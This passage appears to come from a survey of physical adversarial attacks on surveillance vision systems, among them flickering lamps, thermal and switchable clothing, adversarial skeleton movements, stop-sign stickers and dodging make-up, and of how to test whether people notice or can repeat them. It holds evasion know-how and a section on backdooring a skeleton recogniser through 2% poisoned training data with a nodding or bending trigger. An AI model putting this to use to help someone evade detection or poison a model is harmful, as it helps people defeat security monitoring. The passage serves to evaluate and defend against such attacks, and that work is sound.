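A printed pattern has to look ordinary because people and cameras see much the same thing. Some attacks instead exploit differences between the camera and the eye.

An action recogniser that works on video processes a sequence of frames, so it can react to small changes in brightness or colour from one frame to the next. A person looking at the same scene tends to overlook such faint changes. Nguyen and colleagues review an attack by Pony and colleagues that uses this difference by making an LED lamp flicker in a computed pattern.

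Unlike a patch, a lamp can affect the whole scene, including the background, but it changes every part in roughly the same way. If the light shifts the red, green and blue values of each frame uniformly, the attacker can choose only 300 numbers for a 100-frame clip. A digital attack on the same number of frames, each 224 by 224 pixels, could set about 15 million. Having so few numbers to choose makes the lamp attack weaker in principle but easy to repeat, because the lamp can play the same sequence every time and the actor can move normally.

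The flicker pattern must work from any starting point, because the attacker cannot know which frame the recogniser will treat as the first of a clip. The lamp must also contribute a noticeable share of the light. Wang and colleagues point out that optical attacks are controllable and stealthy but sensitive to ambient light, so they are poorly suited to a sunlit square. The attack would probably also have less effect on a system like the Sopra Steria demonstrator, whose action recogniser receives joint positions but no colours, because the flicker would first have to disturb the model that finds the joints.

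If the light changes from frame to frame at 30 frames a second, the flicker is also slow enough for people to notice when it is strong, so the attack depends on small changes. People who do notice it may take it for a faulty lamp, which is an ordinary sight in a station.

Infrared attacks are possible because many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Sharif and colleagues describe an early pair of glasses with infrared lamps that added so much noise to the image that a face detector failed. They judged the glasses neither inconspicuous nor deniable. The lamps were visible on the wearer's face, and anyone who checked the footage could see the noise.

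Some systems, especially for access control, use near-infrared cameras. Because their images vary less than colour photographs, many people have assumed that these systems are harder to attack. Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested this assumption in *Accessorize in the Dark* with attacks designed for such cameras and adapted to physical use. The printability constraint changes because it depends on how a material reflects infrared light, not on its colour. Two fabrics that look black to a guard can differ in brightness in a near-infrared image.

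Thermal cameras register heat from the body and its clothing. A printed pattern has almost no effect on them if the whole shirt is the same temperature. Attackers have therefore used carriers that create temperature differences, such as the small bulbs, special clothing and warm or cold blocks listed by Dela Cruz and colleagues. People nearby cannot see the heat, but they may well see the bulbs. An operator watching the thermal feed sees unexplained bright or dark shapes on the person's chest.

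An unusual sensor can also force the attacker to use a more striking pattern. An event camera records when each pixel becomes brighter or darker, rather than complete frames. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes clothing designed to evade a detector that uses one. The camera does not register colour, so the design consists of black and white blocks. These are easy to print, but people can easily notice such high contrast over a whole outfit.

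The digital results also depended heavily on the detector's confidence threshold, the minimum confidence at which it counts a person as detected. At a threshold of 0.25, the best pattern hid the wearer for the entire sequence in 63% of cases. This fell to 30% at a threshold of 0.1 and to 1.4% at 0.01. Lin and colleagues also made the clothing and report that it substantially weakened detection in real scenes.

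### Clothing for two sensors

Sites that operate at night often combine a visible-light camera with a thermal one, which makes both requirements harder to meet. A pattern of coloured ink may fool the visible-light detector and leave the thermal image unchanged, while a heated pad does the reverse. If the system raises an alert when either detector finds a person, the attack has to fool both at once, so its success rate cannot exceed its rate against the more resistant detector.

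The carrier also has to look ordinary in both colour and thermal images, which Dela Cruz and colleagues describe as negotiating two appearance spaces with different physics. On a colour image, an ordinary shirt may carry a picture or a logo. On a thermal image, a clothed person normally shows gradual transitions between warmer and cooler areas, so a sharp-edged shape stands out. If an inspector who checks both images had a 10% chance of noticing the pattern in the colour image and a 50% chance in the thermal image, and these chances were independent, the attack would go unnoticed with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.5$, or 45%. A natural-looking print reduces only the chance of being noticed in the colour image.

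Early designs for fooling both visible-light and thermal detectors, from about 2023, were always visible. They relied on the outline of a patch to fool both, and the colours of a later one were chosen partly for their effect on the thermal image. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer turns on a heating element. The heat makes the black surface transparent, exposing a printed pattern, and the warm area forms a shape on the thermal image. The pattern begins to appear after 30 seconds and is complete within 50.

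In digital tests on standard collections of photographs, Long and colleagues measured the share of people whom each detector no longer found.

| Detector | Visible light: Thys and colleagues | Visible light: switchable design | Thermal: earlier infrared blocks | Thermal: switchable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.6% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 31.4% | 49.9% | 75.1% | 88.6% |
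| Faster R-CNN | 29.7% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 25.2% | 38.4% | 65.8% | 80.2% |

The visible-light detectors were harder to evade. If the two YOLOv3 rates applied to the same scene and were independent, the attack would evade both detectors in $0.544 \times 0.854$, or about 46%, of cases. This is only a rough estimate, because the visible and thermal photographs came from different collections.

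Long and colleagues report that the finished garments had a success rate above 80% across real scenes that included a street, a shopping mall and a lift. This is surprising given the digital results for visible light, because attacks usually weaken when moved from digital tests to the physical world, as the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues did. This may be partly because they made garments only from the ten designs with the best digital results. The pattern could also cover up to 50 by 50 cm, a larger area than the patch of Thys and colleagues. The garment worked on both sensors at distances of up to 30 metres and at angles within 35 degrees. Farther away, only the thermal part worked.

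The switch determines when people can notice the attack, but the activated pattern does not have to look natural. Before activation, a guard sees a plain black T-shirt, and a thermal camera shows nothing odd. Bystanders can see the pattern once it is on, as can an auditor who later watches the clip. The transition may be more suspicious than the pattern, because ordinary shirts do not change their design. At a normal walking pace, the wearer covers about 70 metres in 50 seconds, so other cameras on the approach may record the change.

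Switching also adds constraints that a printed shirt does not have. The heating element needs power, and the surface changes at about 30 °C, so on a hot summer day the pattern could appear before the wearer wants it. The surface must also cool to slightly below that temperature to turn black again, so turning the garment off does not hide the pattern at once.

Dela Cruz and colleagues consider this garment a sign of a wider change toward combining wearability, several sensors and control over timing in one carrier. They argue that tests should therefore state whether a carrier is always active or only sometimes, and how easily people can tell it from normal clothing in each state. Long and colleagues measured whether detectors found the wearer, but not whether a tracker already following the person in the black T-shirt would lose them when the pattern appeared.

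## Testing whether people notice

Researchers often say that a physical attack looks natural, but few check with viewers. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which their designers called natural or stealthy. Eleven of these 20 claims had no experiment to support them. Five were tested with people, but the procedures differed so much that the results are hard to compare.

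### Choices in a human study

An assessor should check whether viewers saw stick figures, video or the live scene, because each matches what a different kind of inspector would see. The study tests paired imperceptibility if viewers also saw the original, and inconspicuousness if they saw only the adversarial version.

Instructions and viewing time also matter, because warning participants about attacks or replaying the footage slowly makes an attack easier to notice. Students may not look at footage the way people who monitor it for a living do.

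Five studies illustrate the range of designs. Wang and colleagues tested SMART, their attack on skeleton recognisers, and *BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) used much the same procedure to test its own attack. Sharif and colleagues tested the eyeglass frames that their neural network generated, Li and colleagues tested patterns on cars, and Chang and colleagues tested altered movements without identifying the originals. For the two studies that showed an original, the table describes the strictest of several tests.

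| Study | What viewers saw | Original shown | Task | Viewing time | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Moving skeletons | Yes | Say whether the second movement is a changed version of the first | 6 seconds | 41 people aged 18 to 37 |
| Diao and colleagues | Moving skeletons | Yes | Say whether the two movements differ | 6 seconds, played twice | 50 people aged 20 to 54 |
| Sharif and colleagues | Flat pictures of frames | No | Say whether the pattern is real or comes from an algorithm | About 3 minutes for 30 pairs of glasses | 301 people recruited online |
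| Li and colleagues | Still images of simulated cars | No | Rate naturalness from 1 to 5 | 2.5 seconds | 126 people from a campus, average age 22 |
| Chang and colleagues | Moving skeletons | No | Pick the movements most likely to contain an attack | No limit | Volunteers, number not stated |

None of the five showed viewers a person carrying out an attack, on video or live, so the results on movement apply mainly to an engineer looking at joint positions.

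### Sensitivity and false alarms

A viewer who calls every clip suspicious will catch every attack, so the share of attacks that viewers notice means little without the share of clean clips that they also flag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of attacked clips the viewer flags, and $F$ is the share of clean clips the viewer flags. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A $d'$ of zero means the viewer cannot tell attacked clips from clean ones.

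Suppose a viewer flags 60% of attacked clips and 40% of clean ones. Then $z(0.6) \approx 0.253$ and $z(0.4) \approx -0.253$, so $d'$ is about 0.51, which is somewhat better than guessing. In a laboratory test where half of the clips contain an attack, 60% of this viewer's flags would be correct.

At a real site, attacks are rare. If one clip in 1,000 contains an attack, then 100,000 clips include 100 attacked ones and 99,900 clean ones. The viewer flags 60 of the attacked clips and 39,960 of the clean ones, so the share of correct flags is

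$$\frac{60}{60 + 39{,}960} \approx 0.15\%$$

About one in 667 flags would be a real attack. Even if a far better viewer flagged 90% of attacked clips and 1% of clean ones, only about 8% of the flags would be correct. A laboratory result can therefore show that an attack is visible without showing that anyone could find it in a day's footage.

### Movements next to their originals

SMART looks for a movement that fools the recogniser while keeping a measure of visible distortion small. With $x$ and $x'$ for the original and altered joint positions, two dots for acceleration and $B$ for the list of bone lengths, the measure is

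$$L_p = 0.3\left(0.6\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + 0.4\lVert \ddot{x} - \ddot{x}' \rVert_2^2\right) + 0.7\lVert B(x) - B(x') \rVert_2^2$$

with the bone term averaged over the frames. The acceleration term makes the altered movement speed up and slow down when the original does. Wang and colleagues preferred this to simply smoothing the movement, which would weaken a jump.

The SMART study tested each part of its measure by showing people pairs of altered movements and asking which looked more natural. Viewers most often preferred the full version, SMART, followed by versions that controlled positions and accelerations, positions only, and positions and bone lengths. Keeping bone lengths steady evidently does little on its own to make a movement look natural. When viewers preferred SMART to the positions-only version, SMART had generally moved the joints further, which is direct evidence that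 a larger perturbation can look better than a smaller one.

Another test checked whether people could still recognise the action. Viewers saw a movement and chose between its true label and the label that the attacked recogniser gave it. They chose the true label in 93.3% of cases. *SMART* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the exceptions to actions that were already ambiguous in the recordings, such as hopping that the recogniser labelled as jumping. Labels as different as "kicking" and "drinking water" would be much harder to confuse.

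In the strictest test, viewers saw an original movement beside either an identical copy or an altered version. They missed 81.9% of the alterations, even though the researchers also played the clips at a third of normal speed. This is impressive for a paired test, but interpreting it fully requires the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues say that most participants were close to 100% accurate on identical pairs. If participants reported a difference in 1% of identical pairs, noticing 18.1% of the altered ones would give a $d'$ of about 1.4; at 10%, $d'$ would be about 0.4. At the lower false-alarm rate, these viewers would be much more sensitive than the viewer in the example above, although they flagged far fewer attacks.

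The way participants were screened may also have raised the figure. Wang and colleagues discarded anyone who scored below 80% on the identical pairs. This removed people who often reported differences that weren't there, but a participant who answered "no difference" every time would have scored 100% on those pairs and counted as missing every attack. Including a few pairs with an obvious change would have caught them.

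The result also depends on the recogniser. According to the 2019 version, the main study used only attacks on the 2s-AGCN recogniser. A further comparison on HDM05 covered three recognisers and included the attack by Liu and colleagues, which preserves bone lengths exactly and learns to avoid implausible poses. The table gives the share of altered movements that viewers did not notice.

| Recogniser under attack | SMART | Attack by Liu and colleagues |
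|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 42.2% | 32.2% |
| ST-GCN | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2s-AGCN | 80.8% | 49.3% |

Both attacks fooled each recogniser in more than 98% of cases, so they differed in how often people noticed them. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the rival attack's perceptual failures to broken motion dynamics. But people also noticed SMART more than half the time when it targeted HRNN. Claims that an attack is imperceptible should therefore name the recogniser, because some recognisers are fooled only by larger changes.

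BASAR, the attack by Diao and colleagues, needs only the recogniser's final label. It starts from a movement that the recogniser already puts in another class and brings it gradually closer to the original, while correcting the bone lengths and keeping the joints within the range of a human body. Viewers missed 89.9% of the alterations in the side-by-side test. The correction is sometimes incomplete, and viewers noticed about 15% of the movements that broke a bone or joint limit, compared with about 5% of those that respected every limit.

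Viewers chose the true label in 79.6% of cases on average, but only in 67.5% when the attack targeted SGN, a recogniser that also uses information about which joint is which. In the remaining third of the SGN cases, viewers agreed with the recogniser's supposedly wrong answer, so the attack had partly turned one action into another. This doesn't help an actor who wants to kick someone, because a movement that people see as drinking water is unlikely to hurt anybody.

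The attacks on SGN also show how an altered movement could be imperceptible in one sense but not the other. On HDM05, the altered movements that fooled SGN were nearly 90 times as far from their originals as those that fooled ST-GCN, yet about 60% of them stayed within human bone and joint limits throughout. Diao and colleagues judge that such movements look natural and could probably fool people who see them alone, but would be unlikely to fool people who can compare them with the originals.

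Both teams left NTU RGB+D out of their viewer studies because its skeletons jitter even without an attack. In a preliminary test by Diao and colleagues, people found it hard to tell whether an NTU movement contained an attack. This noise could help an attacker if the only inspector is an engineer looking at stick figures. It would not help against someone watching the video, because the jitter comes from the sensor and the video shows only the actor's real movements.

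### Glasses and cars without an original

Sharif and colleagues told participants that they were developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns and never mentioned an attack. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order and marked each as real or algorithmic. The frames differed only in colouring.

Participants marked the real designs as real only 61% of the time, probably in part because the pictures were flat and not photorealistic. That makes 61% the right standard of comparison for attack frames, so Sharif and colleagues call the frames inconspicuous if participants mark them as real about as often as the real designs.

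| Frames | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New method, all frames | 47% |
| New method, frames for physical attacks | 45% |
| Earlier method, frames for physical attacks | 34% |
| Earlier method, digital attacks | 31% |
| Earlier method, digital attacks with a cap on the largest pixel change | 30% |

By this standard the new frames were still conspicuous on average, though less so than the earlier digital frames. Participants marked 53% of the new frames and 39% of the real ones as algorithmic. If that counts as flagging them, $d'$ is about 0.35, compared with about 0.78 for the earlier frames. Capping the largest pixel change did not make the frames less conspicuous, as one would expect if norms are a poor guide to appearance.

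Averages understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker needs only one convincing pair. Participants marked the best 14% of the new physical frames as real at least 60% of the time, as often as the better half of the real designs. Frames made for more ambitious attacks looked less realistic. Participants marked 52% of the digital frames made for one wearer as real, but only 38% of those meant to work for many wearers.

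The study shows that some attack patterns can pass as a designer's work, but not how a guard would react to them on someone's face.

Li and colleagues studied camouflage on cars, but their method would suit clothing equally well. They rendered 2,688 images in the driving simulator CARLA, covering five published attacks and two harmless controls, a plain car and one with ordinary decorative paint. At least ten people rated each image. Without the decorated control, a low rating might show only that people find any decorated car unusual. A study of adversarial T-shirts would need ordinary shirts with bold prints for the same reason.

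The plain car scored 3.93 for naturalness on average and the most natural attack scored 2.77, although some of these attacks came from papers that called them natural. Ratings rose when the car was further away, when the light was brighter, and at certain camera angles. Changing the conditions alone raised the score by up to 35%. It also changed how the attacks ranked. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam over the whole collection, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A test from a single viewpoint could therefore produce either ranking.

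The participants' eye movements suggest one reason for the differences. Participants gave a car lower ratings when they looked more at it and less at its surroundings. An actor in surveillance footage would usually have the same disadvantage, because operators look for people.

Automatic measures did not match the human ratings well. Their rank correlation with the ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.46 for structural similarity and 0.11 for LPIPS, a widely used neural-network measure. Li and colleagues trained a network on their own ratings, and its correlation was 0.75 on simulated images but only 0.43 on 504 real photographs. A good automatic score is therefore weak evidence that people would find an attack natural.

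### Natural movements without an original

Chang and colleagues object to judging a movement by its closeness to an original. Natural movements are sparse among all possible sequences of joint positions, so most sequences close to a natural movement are unnatural, such as a smooth walk with a slight tremor added. Comparing the altered movement with a single recording gives an attack little information about which small changes a body would make. The recogniser does not provide this information either, because it learns to separate classes of movement, not to reject impossible ones.

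The attack therefore uses a diffusion model trained on many recordings. By learning to remove random noise from movements, the model learns which changes make a movement more like real ones of a given class. The attack compares the model's output for the original movement under its true label with its output for the altered movement under a randomly chosen wrong label, and uses this comparison to adjust the altered movement. It still takes distance from the original into account, but also considers how probable the altered movement is. It uses the recogniser's output only to decide when to stop the search.

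To measure naturalness without an original, they use the fourth derivative of joint position over time:

$$\text{naturalness} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{d^4 J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt$$

$J(t)$ is the position of a joint at time $t$, and $T$ is the length of the movement. Velocity is the first derivative of position and acceleration is the second, so the fourth describes how abruptly the rate of change of acceleration varies. Muscles switch on and off smoothly, so a natural movement should have a low score. As written, the formula would let positive and negative values cancel, leaving only a difference between the start and end of the clip, so a usable score has to average the size of the derivative.

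The measure is extremely sensitive to tremor, including the shaking wrist that can pass the speed limit of Zheng and colleagues. At 30 frames a second, the fourth derivative of that wrist's position, estimated from successive frames, is more than 8,000 times that of a wrist swaying smoothly over the same distance once a second.

However, smoothness is not the same as naturalness. A figure gliding across the floor at constant speed with rigid legs would get a perfect score of zero, while a real kick would score worse than a slow walk. Chang and colleagues therefore also measured whether the feet slid along the ground and how much the bone lengths varied between frames.

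They ran their main tests on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset of people moving in 100 styles. All four recognisers used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input so that small perturbations tend to lose their effect. The figures below are averages across the four recognisers, and lower values are better in the last three columns. I-FGSM is a standard attack that follows the recogniser's gradients.

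| Attack | Success rate | Fourth-derivative score | Foot sliding | Bone-length variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 100% | 16.4 | 0.079 | 3.06 |
| SMART | 34% | 111.3 | 0.159 | 3.96 |
| I-FGSM | 79% | 169.3 | 0.168 | 15.11 |

SMART's success rate is low partly because the test used random noise, which SMART was not designed to handle. When Chang and colleagues adapted it by averaging over the noise, its success against one of the recognisers rose from 43% to 81%. They did not repeat this for the other three, so the 34% average probably understates what an informed attacker could achieve with SMART. But the adapted movements looked much worse, if the measures are right. The fourth-derivative score rose from 98 to 341 and the bone-length variation from 4 to 33. The fairer comparison therefore supports the advantage over SMART in naturalness more strongly than the advantage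 in success rate.

This advantage is almost invisible on NTU RGB+D. The five attacks compared all have fourth-derivative scores between 396 and 413, and SMART has slightly steadier bones than the new method. Sensor noise in the recordings masks whatever the attacks add. Many claims of natural movement in this field rest on NTU data alone, so they provide little evidence of how the same attack would look on clean skeletons.

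Chang and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge the movements. The volunteers saw batches of original and altered movements from one class and picked those most likely to contain an attack. They picked the new method's movements least often. This design fits an engineer who has reason to be suspicious and reviews skeletons without an original to compare them with. The size of the advantage is hard to judge without the number of volunteers. The picks also need to be compared with chance, because if a fifth of the movements in a batch are altered, volunteers who pick at random will be right a fifth of the time.

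Chang and colleagues claim that earlier attacks are inherently perceptible, yet viewers missed four in five of SMART's changes. Both results can hold because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues attacked undefended recognisers with at most 300 search steps, while Chang and colleagues allowed 2,000 steps against recognisers that added noise as a defence. Overcoming a defence probably takes larger changes, which are easier to see. A defence that an attacker can beat may therefore still be useful if beating it makes the attack visible.

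### Laboratory viewers and working inspectors

Attacks were easy to find in these studies because participants knew to judge each item's appearance and attacked items were common. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, half of the glasses were attack designs. Working inspectors look for very rare events, which people are bad at spotting. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with moving images.

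*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare. Fewer than 1% of the cases in their work settings contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

The cause is mostly a change in how readily people respond. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, screeners flag fewer bags, both with and without threats, so hits and false alarms fall together. If the viewer with a $d'$ of 0.51 became cautious enough to flag only 1% of clean clips, with no change in sensitivity, the share of attacked clips flagged would drop from 60% to about 3%. A study that reported only the 60% would therefore be badly misleading about how often people in a control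 room would notice an attack.

Operators may also never look at the relevant screen. In *Looking for trouble*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) recorded where two trained operators looked during live shifts. The operators spent surprisingly little time on the wall of camera feeds. They mostly watched a single monitor, which they switched to whichever feed they expected to show trouble. They would miss an attack on a feed they weren't watching, however strange it looked.

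Trained CCTV operators differ from untrained viewers in ways that could work against an attacker. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, showed real CCTV clips to both groups and found that the operators agreed more closely with one another about where to look and what was suspicious. But they could agree and still be wrong, and operators who look in the same places may all miss the same cue, such as a trembling elbow. A second operator would then add less protection than one whose attention was independent of the first's.

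Working as a CCTV operator doesn't guarantee training either. Of the 11 working operators in *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, only four had formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour, although on average they watched CCTV for ten hours a day. But operators have knowledge of a particular site that no campus participant can have. They may know that nobody wears a heavy coat in the ticket hall in July, or that the lamp above the barrier worked yesterday.

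Laboratory tests are better evidence that people will miss a change than that they will notice it. If attentive viewers cannot see a change with the original beside them and a slow replay, an auditor with only the altered clip is unlikely to see it either, provided the footage is of similar quality. But an operator may miss a change that laboratory viewers see. Researchers can also rank two attacks by how noticeable they are if the same people judged both under the same conditions, although the ranking may not hold for another camera angle.

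A more realistic test would hide a few attacks in ordinary footage and show it to working operators without warning them. Researchers rarely attempt this because it takes so much viewing time. If only 1% of clips contain an attack, collecting 100 judgements of attacked clips requires 10,000 judgements in total. At six seconds each, that is almost 17 hours of viewing, and it would take ten times as long with one attack in 1,000 clips.

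## Testing whether a real person can repeat the attack

An attack that goes unnoticed is a threat only if someone can perform it. To show that an attack is reproducible, researchers must have people perform it several times in front of a camera and report how often it works. Few do this, so an assessor needs to know what the weaker tests fail to show.

### What each kind of test can reveal

The table lists kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

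| Test | What it can reveal that weaker tests cannot |
|---|---|
| Edited data | Whether the model makes the error at all |
| Rendered scene | Whether the perturbation survives a simulated camera and the detector or pose estimator behind it |
| Print and recapture | Whether it survives real ink, light, lenses and image compression |
| One staged performance | Whether a person can wear, carry or perform it |
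| Several actors on different days | Whether success depended on one person's body or skill, or on that day's conditions |
| Unfamiliar cameras and models | Whether it works at a site that the attacker could not copy in advance |

Using edited data, Zheng and colleagues showed that a recogniser errs when it receives exactly the computed joint positions. Liu, Akhtar and Mian went further by rendering videos, but an animated figure always follows its coordinates. A movement cannot be printed, so the next test after rendering is to have a person perform it.

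Researchers can test an attack on an unfamiliar model much earlier than the table suggests, because they only need to feed the edited data to a second model. If the attack does poorly there, nobody needs to rehearse it. Most of the altered actions that Zheng and colleagues computed on one recogniser failed against others. An unfamiliar camera is harder to simulate, because its lens, resolution and built-in image processing all change what the model receives.

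In their survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues propose a similar five-stage scale. It starts with digital tests on a single model, followed by short-range laboratory tests of a printed or worn carrier. The later stages add changes of distance and camera, then tracking over many frames, and finally combined visible and thermal sensing with carriers that the wearer can switch on. Most papers cover only the early stages. They also ask that any report of an attack state how long the failure persists, whether it holds across sensors, how it varies with camera and distance, and how realistic the carrier is.

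These criteria suit clothing better than movement, because none of the five stages requires different people to perform the attack, or the same person to repeat it on another day. This omission may matter little for a T-shirt, but the main difficulty with an altered kick is reproducing it.

### Why a movement is hard to repeat exactly

In Zheng and colleagues' untargeted attack on the HCN recogniser, the average change in a joint angle was at most 5.7 degrees at the middle penalty setting. A turn of that size moves the wrist at the end of a 25 cm forearm by about 2.5 cm. An actor reproducing the attack will make errors, and so will the software that estimates the pose. The next table shows how some modest errors would affect a wrist moving at 1 m/s, filmed at 30 frames a second.

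| Assumed error | Resulting error at the wrist |
|---|---|
| The actor is one frame late | 3.3 cm |
| A two-second movement takes 5% longer | 10 cm by the end |
| A 60 cm reach is 5% too short | 3 cm |
| The pose estimator is off by 3 pixels, on a person 1.7 m tall who fills 170 pixels | 3 cm |

Each of these errors is larger than the perturbation. Their sizes are assumed, not measured, and they do not prove that the attack would fail. An actor who is late throughout delays the whole movement, so the perturbation may be preserved. The perturbation also involves many joints and frames, and some errors may cancel out. But the actor would still be trying to reproduce a change smaller than the ordinary differences between attempts.

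Practice could improve an actor's timing and reach, but it would not reduce the pose estimator's errors, which depend on the camera, the clothing and the angle of the body. A system that estimates depth from a flat image has another source of error that the actor cannot control.

Researchers could directly measure how much of the problem comes from the actor. Boston University's *BodyLogin Dataset* (2014) offers a suitable design, although it studies gestures as passwords. It used a Kinect to record people in two sessions. In the first they made gestures naturally, and in the second they tried to forge someone else's. A study of altered actions could show actors the computed movement, record their attempts and measure how far each joint strays from its target. If the recogniser still gave the right answer, these measurements would help to show whether the actor had missed the target or the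 target itself no longer worked through a real camera.

An attack on trackers gives some idea of how much less effective an attack becomes when real people carry it out instead of software-controlled figures. A typical tracker predicts where each person will be in the next frame, assuming they walk steadily in a straight line, and matches the predictions to the boxes from the detector. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) showed in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that an attacker can sometimes pass their identity number to another pedestrian just by how they walk. In 100 simulated surveillance scenes, a software-controlled figure succeeded every time against SORT, the tracker for which the team had computed the paths. The same paths succeeded in 74% to 93% of cases against five other trackers.

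The researchers then walked past a rooftop camera themselves, making 40 attempts with each of two simplified manoeuvres. When attacker and target wore similar clothes, the success rate ranged from 0% to 45%, depending on the tracker. With different clothes, the highest rate was 32.5%. Even without an attack, the trackers confused two people in up to 14% of cases when their paths crossed, so some of these successes would have happened anyway.

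Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the skill the manoeuvre requires. Two other differences also contributed. The walkers did not attempt the computed paths, which would have required precise motor control, and real pedestrians blocked the camera's view of each other, while the simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes. The comparison therefore does not isolate human imprecision. Walking a path takes much less precision than placing an elbow within a few degrees, so an attack that depends on exact joint positions would probably lose more of its effectiveness.

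### Movements with room for error

*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* argues that actors cannot match digitally computed joint positions. Its attack instead uses a coarse trigger movement planted in the training data.

In tests with real people and models trained on NTU RGB+D with 2% poisoned data, the attack succeeded in 67% to 71% of cases when the trigger was nodding and in 89% to 92% when it was bending.

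Nodding and bending tolerate error because the model has learned a kind of movement instead of a set of positions, so two people can bend at different speeds and to different depths and still perform the same movement. Bending may have worked better because it moves more joints over greater distances, which makes the movement harder to lose in sensor noise. It is also easier for a guard to see. The actor again has to choose between a discreet movement and a dependable one, and nodding, the more discreet of the two, failed about three times in ten.

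These results are good evidence that people can perform a coarse trigger, but they are no evidence that anyone can perform the altered kick of Zheng and colleagues, a different threat that involves no tampering with the training data. Altering 2% of a training set of 40,000 recordings means altering 800 of them. Nodding at the camera should achieve nothing unless the attacker has tampered with the data. Once the tampering has succeeded, the actor needs no further computation, and an accomplice could use the same trigger. Anyone who claims that "skeleton attacks work in the physical world" should therefore state whether the attacker altered the training data or only the movement.

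### Stop signs from fifteen positions

When the adversarial pattern is on a fixed object, nobody has to perform the attack, so tests can concentrate on the camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tried to make two classifiers read it as a speed limit sign. They said there was no standard method for testing physical attacks, and proposed one with a laboratory stage and a field stage.

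In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away. An attempt counted only if the classifier had correctly named the unaltered sign from the same position. Without this rule, a classifier that misread even unaltered signs at 12 metres would have made the attack look successful. Stickers in the style of abstract art produced the chosen label from all 15 positions against one classifier and from 12 against the other. Stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded from 10 positions.

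The failures did not follow a simple pattern. Against the second classifier, the art stickers failed at 15 degrees from about 3 metres, but worked at 30 degrees from the same distance. A test that covered only the easiest and hardest positions could have missed this failure. An actor who walks across a surveillance camera's view passes through many combinations of angle and distance.

For the field stage, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 32 km/h, recording from about 76 metres away. They classified every tenth frame. The art stickers produced the chosen label in 84.8% of sampled frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second. These results are impressive for a moving camera, but the frames come from very few drives, so they are better evidence of how the attack handles changes in distance than changes from one day to another.

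The team also cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, one classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on average, and the other 60%. In a surveillance system, a detector does the cropping, and its boxes shift slightly from frame to frame, so testing on neat crops removes a difficulty that the attacker would face on site. Unlike a shirt, a stop sign is also flat, rigid and fixed to a post.

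### Make-up in a corridor

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial make-up on ten men and ten women, many more people than in most studies. They put each participant on the watchlist of a face recognition system. Software chose where to add ordinary-looking make-up to a photograph of each face, and a make-up artist copied the result onto the person. The team computed the make-up using one face recognition model and tested it against a different one.

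Each participant walked along a corridor three times, past two cameras with different angles and lighting.

| Make-up | Frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant |
|---|---|
| None | 47.57% |
| Random, at a similar or greater strength | 33.73% |
| Computed | 1.22% |

The random make-up control shows that make-up in general accounts for only a small part of the effect. The system recognised a bare face in fewer than half of the frames, so the attack only had to prevent those recognitions. This is easier than fooling a system that recognises its target nearly every time.

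The study covers several actors, two cameras and a model that the attacker had not seen, but each person walked only once in each condition. One man's recognition rate rose from 27% without make-up to 33% with random make-up, while one woman's fell from 35% to 4%. The random make-up may have affected the two faces differently, but part of the difference could come from how they held their heads. Only repeated walks could separate these causes. A second session would also show how well the artist could copy the same design.

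The system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. One man who wore the computed make-up had a recognition rate of 8.7% on the second camera and zero on the first. These rates are consistent with six recognised frames out of 69, which would be one short of an alert. A slower walk might have triggered an alert, although the average recognition rate of 1.22% does not show this.

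Guetta and colleagues support their claim that the make-up is inconspicuous by citing its everyday colours and techniques and a measure of how colourful it is. The claim is plausible for many faces, but make-up that attracts no attention on one person may stand out on another, and a guard who knows the person could compare it with how they usually look.

### Printed textures and new camera paths

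In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked models that process video instead of single images. They attached a printed texture to objects that people handled and filmed the scene with the object moving relative to the camera. Some models had the task of recognising the current action, and others of predicting the next one. The attacker had full access to the model and counted any wrong answer as a success.

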